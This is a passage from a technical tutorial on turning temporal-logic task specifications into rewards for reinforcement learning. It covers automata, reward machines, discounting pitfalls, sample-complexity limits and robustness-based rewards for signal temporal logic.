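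Rewards that depend on the history are called non-Markovian, and standard algorithms cannot use them directly. The solution is to add the relevant part of the history to the state, as Ng and colleagues did with the visited flags. Here a single bit that records whether the agent has visited t is enough. In the grid with the key, the full environment state already shows whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, so it contains most of the history the reward depends on. An automaton built from a formula records the relevant history even when the environment state does not.

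### From formula to automaton

One way to build the automaton is to track what the agent still has to do after each step. Bacchiani does this with progression, a procedure that uses the current label to rewrite the formula into the part that the rest of the run must satisfy. While the agent has neither found the key nor touched lava, the whole formula remains. Once it has the key, F(door ∧ F goal) ∧ G ¬lava remains. Each distinct remaining formula becomes a state of the automaton, which has five states in this example.

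| State | What remains | Moves on when | If lava | Accepts if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava | key: to q₁ | to q₄ | no |
| q₁ | F(door ∧ F goal) ∧ G ¬lava | door: to q₂ | to q₄ | no |
| q₂ | F goal ∧ G ¬lava | goal: to q₃ | to q₄ | no |
| q₃ | G ¬lava | never | to q₄ | yes |
| q₄ | false | never | stays | no |

In all other cases the automaton stays in its current state. Because F includes the present step, a label with several propositions can move the automaton forward by more than one state in a single step. For example, the label {key, door} takes it from q₀ directly to q₂. Formally, a transition function δ gives the next state for every pair of state and label. With five states and the 16 possible labels over four propositions, δ has 80 entries, which the table compresses.

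Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) uses this known result to build automata state by state, with a formula attached to each state as in the table. Camacho and colleagues describe the more common method, in which a program first builds a nondeterministic automaton, one that may have several possible next states, and then converts it into a deterministic one.

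The automaton in the table never moves from q₁ back to q₀, so an agent cannot earn a second reward by dropping the key and picking it up again, as it could with the flat pickup bonus. An agent that has reached the accepting state q₃ can still violate the specification by entering lava. A program that rewards arrival in q₃ should therefore end the episode there, as MiniGrid does, or withhold the reward until the run is over.

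### Pairing the automaton with the environment

The agent now acts on product states (s, q), which pair the environment state with the automaton state. If it takes action a in (s, q), the probability of arriving in (s′, q′) is

p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the environment transitions as before and the automaton updates its state in response. The reward is 1 when the automaton enters q₃ and 0 at every other step. This reward depends only on the current and next product states, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from it. Without discounting, an episode's return is 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected return therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, but this may not hold with discounting.

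Bacchiani warns that the automaton must read the label of the state the agent enters. If it reads the label of the state the agent leaves, it never processes the last state of the episode, which may be the one with the lava. Camacho and colleagues split every step into three so that existing planning software could handle the product: the agent acts, the automaton updates, and the program gives any reward. This triples the horizon, so they replace γ with its cube root to keep the discount per original step the same.

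Here is a successful episode in the grid:

| Step | Event | Label | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts | none | q₀ | 0 |
| 6 | It takes the key | {key} | q₁ | 0 |
| 14 | It opens the door | {key, door} | q₂ | 0 |
| 25 | It reaches the goal | {key, door, goal} | q₃ | 1 |

Suppose another agent does the same up to step 14 but steps on lava at step 19. The label is {key, door, lava}, the automaton moves from q₂ to q₄, and the episode ends with a return of 0. An agent that turned on the spot until time ran out would finish in q₀, also with a return of 0. The automaton's states show that the agent that stepped on lava had completed two of the three subgoals, but both agents receive the same return.

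### Reward machines

In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed the reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards on its transitions. They argued that reward functions are code somebody wrote, and that there is little reason to hide this code from the agent. An agent that can inspect the code may learn faster than one that only receives the rewards.

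A reward machine consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, terminal states, a function that gives the next state for each label, and a function that gives the reward. In the running example of *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets coffee. When the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot breaks a decoration, the machine stops and gives no reward. The labels in this paper come from a labelling function that takes the whole transition (s, a, s′), so it can also label events such as "opened the door on this step".

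A designer can draw such a machine directly or have a program translate it from a formula. The automaton for the key and the door becomes a reward machine once its move from q₂ to q₃ gives a reward of 1. Machines drawn by hand can also reward intermediate steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes an office task with three stops that give rewards of 1, 2 and 10. When designers reward intermediate steps, they are choosing reward values again, and those values can be wrong.

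In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. The reward machine gave 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had visited A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never went to B. Adding a second machine that ended the episode when the cart stayed too long on the wrong side removed this behaviour in all ten training runs.

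Reward machines can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions describe the patterns that finite automata can recognise, including sequences, loops, choices and safety constraints. Reward machines cannot count without limit, so the reward cannot depend on the total number of times the agent has visited a square.

### Replaying one step from every state

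Suppose the coffee robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. With ordinary learning on the product, the agent learns from this step only that the office isn't a place to get coffee. But the agent has the machine's code, so it can work out that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in u₁, and learn from that hypothetical step too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience.

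After each real transition from s to s′ by action a, the program goes through every non-terminal machine state ū. It computes the state ū′ to which the machine would have moved and the reward r̄ that it would have paid, and then updates the Q-table:

Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α[r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a)],

leaving out the γ term if ū′ is terminal. In the tabular case this adds two lines of code to Q-learning. The machine's state has no influence on how the environment moves, so each hypothetical transition occurs with the same probability as it would in a real run from ū. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning therefore still applies. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose.

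The 2018 version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate table for each machine state. It is identical to the newer version when both use tables. With neural networks, the older version trains one network per machine state, while the newer one trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. The two performed about equally well in a simulated world of moving balls, although the single network had to be larger. At each step, both versions make one update for every non-terminal machine state.

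Counterfactual experience helps most when an agent pursuing one subgoal often reaches another by chance. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the opposite case with a simulated running robot that must pass four markers in a row and gets a large reward only at a fifth. Replaying steps from other machine states cannot produce that reward until the robot has reached the fifth marker. The method helped in some runs, but not reliably. The grid with the key is closer to this case, because the locked door keeps the agent from the goal until it has done everything else, so before its first success it has no step onto the goal to replay.

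They also tried learning a separate policy for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for causing that transition. A higher-level policy, also learned, chooses among them. In the running task, this method gave the agent a reward at every marker, and it did best there. But each separate policy ignores what comes next, so the coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one lies on a shorter overall route to the office.

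### SPECTRL

Jothimurugan and colleagues designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, for tasks that are sequences of subgoals with safety conditions. A specification has one of four forms:

φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂.

Here b is a condition on a single state, such as being within a certain distance of a point. "Achieve b" corresponds to F b. "φ₁ ensuring b" means that the run satisfies φ₁ and b holds at every step. "φ₁; φ₂" means that the run splits into two parts, the first satisfying φ₁ and the second φ₂, and "or" offers a choice. The grid task becomes

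(achieve key; achieve door; achieve goal) ensuring avoid lava.

This is slightly stricter than the LTLf formula, because the subgoal after a semicolon must be reached at a later step than the subgoal before it. The language has no operator for recurring requirements, such as recharging whenever the battery is low.

The compiler in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* turns a specification into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that hold real numbers. In one example, a drone must fly to a point q and then to a point p while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel. The monitor has four states, and its four registers record how close the drone came to each target and to the obstacle, and how low its fuel ran. The compiler uses these values to reward runs by how strongly they satisfy the specification. It also gives the policy extra actions that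 advance the monitor, so the policy chooses when to treat a subgoal as done. A drone just inside the region around q, for instance, could move on or fly closer first.

### Runs that never end

Some tasks never end, such as a robot having to return to each of two rooms forever, which is specified as G F room1 ∧ G F room2. An infinite run has no final state, so its automaton needs a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often, and a reward function derived from the automaton can give a small reward at each of these visits.

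Many of these automata are nondeterministic, so the agent has to guess which transition the automaton should take. For example, F G safe says that from some point on the agent is always safe, and the agent must use an extra action to guess when that point has come. If the guess is wrong, the run from there is not accepted. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an approach based on "good-for-MDPs" automata, for which such guesses do not lower the best policy's probability of satisfying the specification.

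A reward machine without terminal states can also run forever and give a reward for every completed lap. But it cannot express a condition on an infinite run as a whole, which is why *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL in expressiveness. This limitation matters less in practice because training episodes are finite and, as Jothimurugan and colleagues note, fixed-horizon specifications are often sufficient.

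### How large the automaton gets

A chain of n ordered subgoals with one safety condition needs only n + 2 automaton states. If the agent may complete the subgoals in any order, the automaton needs a state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of completed subgoals. For ten subgoals, that is 1,024 states, plus one for failure.

In the worst case, the size of the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A nondeterministic automaton may need a state for every set of subformulas that are still open, and the number of these sets is exponential in the formula's length. Making the automaton deterministic may then require a state for every set of those states. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) gives a family of formulas whose length grows in proportion to n and whose deterministic automata need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is over 4 billion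 at n = 5.

Few tasks that people write come near this worst case. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the automata for LTLf formulas as often quite small in practice. But Gómez Ruiz and colleagues report that automatic translation typically gives automata so large that the original task is hard to recognise in them, so they prefer to draw small ones by hand. Rephrasing the task in terms of the past can also help, because formulas built from statements about the past need only singly exponential automata, according to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025). The grid task is easy to rephrase this way: the agent is on the goal now, the door was open at some point before, the agent had the key at some point before that, and it has never touched lava. For infinite runs, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) builds the automaton from finite-run automata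 that a program can shrink along the way. This can speed up the construction considerably, though the worst case is still doubly exponential.

### Who writes the labels

The formula can be translated into an automaton automatically, but the labelling function usually can't be produced that way. Krug and Neider argue that needing this function keeps reward machines from working with most existing environments, which output a state and a reward but no labels. The function has to be general enough for many tasks and still specific enough for each one, so designers either keep extending it or try to foresee everything it will need. On a real robot, deciding from camera images whether the gripper holds the key may be harder than writing the rest of the specification. Labelling errors can also have permanent effects. If the function reports lava once by mistake, the automaton goes to q₄ and stays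 there.

Krug and Neider replace labels with conditions on the raw state, such as 3 ≤ x ≤ 5, written directly on the transitions of a reward machine. Their second algorithm also learns the machine. It starts with a single state and compares the rewards this machine predicts with those the environment gives. Whenever they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample, finds a machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far, and restarts training. The user supplies either a list of possible conditions or templates whose numbers the algorithm fills in. In their experiments, the new methods matched existing reward-machine methods and beat ordinary baselines. The learning version needs an environment that already gives the right reward, so it can discover the structure of an existing task, but someone still has to specify the reward for a new one.

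Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, keep the specification and remove the hand-written labelling code. In their logic, a proposition can be a first-order formula about numbers, names or database entries. A warehouse robot's first subgoal could be

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ item = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

The translation replaces each such condition with a letter and builds the automaton from the resulting LTLf formula. At each step during training, a solver (a general program for deciding whether such conditions hold) determines which letters are true. The full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas, so Olivieri and colleagues drop the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. The restricted logic is decidable whenever the underlying theory is, as it is for arithmetic on real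 numbers. A new task in the same environment needs only a new formula. The method assumes that the state contains meaningful quantities such as positions and weights, so it doesn't help with raw camera images.

### Still one reward at the end

The derived reward in the grid is as rare with the automaton as without it, and the product of the grid and the automaton has more states for the agent to learn about. Designers therefore usually add further learning signals, such as shaping rewards over the automaton states.

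Olivieri and colleagues found that counterfactual experience alone was not enough when the goal was hard to discover. Their tasks required a simulated car to reach one point and then another, sometimes under further constraints. They combined counterfactual experience with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a state the agent reached in a failed episode as if it had been the goal. Relabeling requires goals that can be expressed in the same variables as the state, which their formulas provide. In every task, the combination performed best or nearly best across 20 runs, and it was the only method that learned to succeed on the hardest parking task.

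### Deadlines and real-valued signals

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued measurements and time limits, so that F[0,30] (|x| < 2) means "x is between −2 and 2 at some point within 30 time units". Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short STL formulas as the events that trigger transitions in a hand-designed reward machine. In one MiniGrid test, the agent takes a key and opens a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents trained with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98 over five runs, while agents trained on the ordinary reward averaged 0.20, also over five runs. The 0.20 average and its spread are consistent with one success in five. The ordinary agents did equally badly on the smallest grid, 6 by 6, but matched the others on the next size up, so chance played a large part. The agents with the machine also observed its state, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the reward.

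*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL formulas into reward machines automatically. Deadlines make this difficult. Suppose the agent must return to a region within one time unit each time it leaves. Each departure starts a new clock while older ones may still be running, and no fixed number of states can track them all. The reward machine therefore keeps a list of clocks, each with its associated automaton states. The list can grow without limit, so in practice the paper caps its length and treats any clock that doesn't fit as a failure.

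In experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, a signal x had to rise above 3 and then fall below −3 without ever leaving the interval from −6 to 6. An automaton with four states can track this task, which has the same structure as the one with the key and the lava. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The researchers report that their agents learned faster and satisfied long specifications more often than agents that received the recent history as part of the state. They also prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the return is lower, the policy satisfies the formula with a probability at least as high as the return.

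## When maximising the derived reward does not maximise satisfaction

For episodes of a fixed length, a program can turn a formula into a reward without changing the task. It gives 1 at the last step, H, if the run satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. With discounting, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability P has an expected return of γᴴP. Since γᴴ is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the known guarantees for learning from rewards, including bounds on how many samples an algorithm needs, therefore also apply to these specifications.

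The reward must come at step H, even if the agent finishes early. In the lava grid, the risky shortcut then no longer earns its reward ten steps sooner. The safe route is worth γᴴ and the shortcut, with its 5 per cent risk, is worth 0.95γᴴ, so the best policy avoids the lava even without a penalty. However, this further delays a reward that is already sparse. The agent also needs to observe how many steps remain, since the best action can depend on that number.

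The formula "eventually reach the target" sets no deadline, so the program has no last step at which to give the reward and must give it during the run. Discounting then makes early success worth more than late success, although both satisfy the formula equally.

### A quick gamble and a slow certainty

Jothimurugan and colleagues show the effect in an environment where the agent has one real choice, at the first step. A risky action leads straight to the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with probability ε at each step. For any ε > 0, the slow action eventually leads to the target with probability 1, so it is the better choice for the formula F target.

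Now let the agent earn 1 for every step it spends in the target, where it stays once it has arrived. If it arrives after k steps, its return is γᵏ/(1 − γ). The risky action gets it there after one step half of the time, so

J(risky) = 0.5γ/(1 − γ).

With the slow action, the agent arrives after k steps with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻², for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Summing the geometric series gives

J(slow) = εγ²/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

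Dividing both returns by γ/(1 − γ) shows that the risky action has the higher return when 0.5 > εγ/(1 − γ + γε). This is the same as 1 − γ + γε > 2γε, or

ε < (1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.0101. With ε = 0.001, the risky action returns 49.5 and the slow one 8.9, so an agent that has learned perfectly picks the risky action, even though it fails half the time. Giving a single reward on arrival instead of one at every step multiplies both returns by 1 − γ, so the threshold does not change.

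The agent spends 1/ε steps in the waiting state on average, so the threshold corresponds to a wait of 99 steps, which is almost exactly the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.9995 would correct the choice for ε = 0.001, but the problem would return in an environment with a small enough ε.

### Every discounted reward fails somewhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that redesigning the reward cannot avoid this problem. Their theorem covers reward machines and even rewards that depend on the whole history, with any discount factor below 1.

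The proof uses a similar environment, with one action that leads to the target and another that leads to a waiting state. At first, the direct action always succeeds and the agent never leaves the waiting state. A faithful reward must then give the direct action a higher return, by some margin. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t total less than half that margin. The proof then changes the probabilities slightly, so that the direct action occasionally fails and the agent can move from the waiting state to the target, but with a probability so small that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Both returns change very little, so the direct action still has the higher return. But waiting now reaches the target with probability 1 and the direct action does not, so waiting is more likely to satisfy the formula.

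The proof relies on the designer fixing the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, which are then chosen to defeat it. Someone who knew ε could choose a suitable γ. The theorem does not establish how much satisfaction the agent loses, and in the proof the direct action may fail very rarely. The loss of one half in the example above comes from one particular reward. Alur and colleagues note that the same argument works for safety formulas such as "never touch lava" if the run never ends.

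### Why no number of samples is enough

An algorithm could try to maximise the satisfaction probability directly, without using discounted rewards. Such an algorithm is usually expected to be probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within the tolerance of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses must depend only on the tolerance, δ and the size of the environment. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

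Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* why they cannot exist for "eventually reach h". Consider two environments, each with a starting state, the target h and a dead end. In the first, action a₁ moves the agent from the starting state to h with probability p, and action a₂ moves it to the dead end with probability p. In the second, the two actions are swapped. In all other cases the agent stays where it is. No transition probability differs by more than p between the environments, yet always choosing a₁ satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can exceed 1/2 in both.

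Until the agent leaves the starting state, it observes exactly the same thing in both. The probability that it sees no departure in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case its policy is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. To keep the failure probability below δ, the algorithm therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 this is 161 samples at p = 0.01, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no bound based on size can hold for every p.

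Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this pair, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten. The number of samples needed depends on p, which is unknown, so an observer cannot tell whether an algorithm has had enough.

The same two environments also rule out a PAC algorithm for the formula "never enter the dead end", and Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "reach the goal eventually" is not. To prove that finitary formulas have PAC algorithms, they use a finite-horizon reward like the one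 at the start of this section.

The simplest remedy is therefore to write a deadline into the formula, though this can change which policy is best. In the earlier example with ε = 0.001, the slow action reaches the target within 500 steps with a probability of only 0.39, so the risky action is better under a 500-step deadline. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the probability rises to 0.63 and the slow action is better. The designer still has to choose a number, but it is a number of steps written in the formula, and the reward agrees with it.

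### Discount factors that depend on the environment

Researchers who want to keep formulas without deadlines have mostly adjusted the discounting. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces the approach to Sadigh and colleagues, who in 2014 used an automaton to generate rewards for an LTL formula. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to that translation and proposed a different one.

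In the 2019 method, as Alur and colleagues describe it, the simulation ends with a small probability 1 − λ each time the automaton reaches an accepting state, and the agent's objective is to make it end. A run that visits accepting states n times ends this way with probability 1 − λⁿ. If it visits them infinitely often, as the formula requires, it ends with probability 1. When λ is close enough to 1, a run that makes only a few visits is very unlikely to end this way, and the best policy for this objective also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

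A 2020 method by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues uses two discount factors, γ₁ in accepting states and a larger γ₂ everywhere else, with a reward of 1 − γ₁ in each accepting state. An agent that stays in accepting states forever has a return of exactly 1 from the moment it arrives, and each step before that multiplies the return by γ₂. In the example with the risky and the slow action, the threshold becomes ε < (1 − γ₂)/γ₂. Setting γ₂ very close to 1 makes the threshold very small, but it never reaches zero.

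Both methods come with a proof that some value of λ or of the discount factors is high enough. The required value depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, and in practice people pick a large default. The more recent *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* similarly proves that a suitable discount factor and a suitable limit on the rewards exist. The proof covers finite environments, and the thesis lists continuous states and actions as an open problem.

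Choosing an extremely high discount factor γ to be safe makes learning harder. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that learning algorithms for discounted rewards converge more slowly and can become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Eventual discounting and discounted logic

Eventual discounting, which Voloshin, Verma and Yue introduced in 2023, applies the discount only at steps that give a positive reward, so waiting for a reward does not reduce its value. In the example, the risky action earns half of what the slow action earns for any ε, so the agent correctly chooses the slow action.

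Sources disagree about whether eventual discounting preserves optimal behaviour. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that it does, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) counts it among the translations that generally do not, unless the discount factor suits the environment. A small calculation supports the second view for tasks that require infinitely many visits. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charging station forever. On one route, it has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking down for good after each visit. On the other, it keeps going forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks down before its first visit. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, the first route earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67, and the second earns 0.6 × 100 = 60. The agent therefore prefers the first route, even though the robot is certain to break down eventually and so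 satisfies the formula with probability 0. Eventual discounting removes the penalty for waiting, but a long run of visits that finally stops can still earn almost as much as an endless one. At γ = 0.999, the routes earn about 167 and 600, so the agent correctly prefers the second.

Discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, changes the logic instead of the reward. Its formulas give more weight to near events than to distant ones, so they translate directly into discounted rewards. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed earlier, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. A designer who writes "eventually" in either logic is asking for "soon", and may get the risky action because it scores higher under the specification. Rewards for how strongly a run satisfies a formula change the objective in a different way.

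### What the agent would have to know

The two environments of Yang and colleagues are hard because p can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If it tries an action 6,905 times in the same state, its chance of missing any given possible transition is below 0.001, so it can be fairly sure what the action does. PAC algorithms for LTL exist when the agent knows such a minimum probability, which transitions are possible, or the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long its behaviour takes to settle into a steady pattern. A warehouse operator might be able to supply a minimum probability from experience with the equipment, but in general these facts are as unknown as the rest of the environment. A method by Ashok and colleagues runs for a set time and returns a policy with a bound on its error, but in the worst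 case that bound is 1, which is uninformative.

An algorithm can also guess the minimum probability, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026). At stage k, the algorithm sets the assumed minimum probability, the tolerance and the allowed failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ, then gathers the samples that a PAC algorithm would need under these assumptions. Eventually the guess is no higher than the true minimum, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, among the finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. From then on, any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities of all stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy is optimal.

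Nobody can tell when that point has come, because it depends on the true minimum probability and the true gap, which are unknown. Palasamudram and colleagues found that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. The method handles reachability, and other LTL formulas reduce to reachability once an automaton tracks them.

### Average rewards

Without discounting, an agent can maximise its long-run average reward per step, which a finite delay does not affect. If the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the target, the risky action has an expected average of 0.5 and the slow action an average of 1, the same as their satisfaction probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that average rewards are faithful for reachability and safety in every finite environment.

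They also found that the obvious reward for "visit the station infinitely often", which is 1 for each visit, fails. An agent that visits once every 100 steps forever always satisfies the formula, but its average reward per step is only 0.01. An agent that visits at every step with probability 0.5, and never visits at all with probability 0.5, has an expected average of 0.5, although it satisfies the formula only half the time. Alur and colleagues showed that no reward machine that reads only labels can avoid this problem, and left open whether other reward machines can.

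*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that, in any finite environment, a reward machine can give rewards for which the best policy is also the best for the formula, if the machine also reads the environment's states and actions. The machine records every transition the agent has made. Once these include a loop that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the agent keeps to that loop. A loop with one visit in 100 steps then earns as much as a loop with a visit at every step. If the agent leaves the loop, the rewards stop until it discovers new transitions.

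Remembering past transitions makes the machine exponentially large. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in the limit by solving discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more accurately than the last. The algorithm has no guarantee after any finite number of samples, and the PAC results show that no such guarantee is possible.

Kazemi and colleagues give a more practical method that works under narrower conditions. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the formula expresses "absolute liveness", which means that nothing the agent has done so far can rule out or guarantee success. Returning to each of two rooms forever meets the second condition, but the lava grid does not, because a single step onto lava permanently violates the formula. Under these conditions the agent can learn in one continuous run, without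 resets. Pairing the environment with an automaton can create states from which the agent cannot return, so they build a reward machine that keeps every product state reachable. In their experiments without resets, the method reliably found optimal policies, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. It can also maximise a second, ordinary reward among the policies that satisfy the formula.

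### Testing the agent against the formula

Even when a formula states a task exactly, the agent can learn a slightly different one, because it maximises only the reward derived from the formula. Hand-designed potentials do better here because they leave the best policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities. For the same reason, adding a potential doesn't help when the derived reward already favours a risky action.

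In episodes with a time limit, the designer can prevent the mismatch by leaving out the discount or by giving the reward at a fixed last step. Many deep learning algorithms discount anyway, but the designer can still detect a poor result by running the trained policy and counting how many episodes satisfy the formula.

Counting is not enough for runs without a limit, because a run that hasn't reached the target yet may still do so. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, asked whether samples can prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof they look for is a function that assigns each state a non-negative number, which must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. The number cannot keep falling forever, so the agent reaches the target with probability 1. They showed that no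 number of samples based on the size of the environment is enough to find such a function or to check a proposed one. If the only way to the target is a rare transition, the samples may miss it and look just like samples from an environment where the agent can never reach the target.

The problem is again solvable when a minimum probability is known. The algorithm of Akshay and colleagues estimates the environment from samples and computes the expected number of steps to the target from each state. If the estimate is accurate enough, these values can be used to prove that the policy also succeeds in the real environment. In their experiments, the proof often remained valid even when the estimate was less accurate than the theory requires.

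## Dense rewards from how strongly a formula is satisfied

If the reward is 1 for satisfying a formula and 0 for violating it, a robot that stops just short of its goal gets the same reward as one that never moves. If the propositions compare numbers, such as "the distance to the goal is below 1 metre", a program can also compute the margin by which each one holds or fails. It combines these margins into the robustness of the run, a real number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it.

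### From margins to one number

The standard definition, which Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use for STL, follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ from step t of a run that ends at step H:

- for f(s) < c it is c − f(sₜ), and for f(s) > c it is f(sₜ) − c;
- for ¬φ it is −ρ(φ, t);
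- for φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and for φ ∨ ψ the larger;
- for G φ it is the smallest ρ(φ, i) over all steps i from t to H, and for F φ the largest.

For φ U ψ, the program computes a value for each step i at which ψ could come true. This value is the smaller of ρ(ψ, i) and the lowest ρ of φ at any step before i. The program keeps the largest of these values. A time limit such as F[0,30] only narrows the range of steps.

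Suppose a robot must at some point get within 1 metre of a goal and must always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle, or F(d_goal < 1) ∧ G(d_obs > 0.5). It drives straight to the goal and passes the obstacle on the way:

| Step | Distance to goal | Goal margin | Distance to obstacle | Obstacle margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
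| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.4, and "always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.3. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 0.3. The run would still satisfy the formula if every distance in the table were off by less than 0.3 metres. The robustness would be −0.2 if the robot had stopped at step 3, and −3 if it had never moved.

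### Robustness as a reward

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used this number as the reward. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), has comparisons like those of STL but doesn't require time limits. In STL, someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge has to guess how long each movement should take, and a bad guess can rule out a task that the robot is able to do. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm must reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

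F G(d_goal < 0.2) ∧ G(d₁ > r₁ ∧ d₂ > r₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The program turns this into nested minima and maxima and gives the result as a single reward at the end of the episode.

The robustness reward helps because it ranks failed runs. Li and colleagues' learning algorithm collects a batch of runs, gives each a weight proportional to exp(ρ/η), where η is a number computed from the batch, and moves the policy towards the weighted average. With a pass-or-fail reward, if every run fails and earns 0, the weights are equal and the update favours no run over another. With robustness, a run that scored −0.2 gets more weight than one that scored −3. But the agent still receives only one number per episode, so the reward is more informative than pass or fail but not dense in the sense of arriving at most steps.

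The paper is inconsistent about whether the last step of a run counts, which matters when implementing TLTL. Its definition of "eventually" covers the steps from t up to but not including t + k, although the run includes step t + k. Applied literally to the table, this definition drops step 4 and lowers the robustness from 0.3 to −0.2. The paper's worked example, however, counts every state.

### Only the worst clause counts

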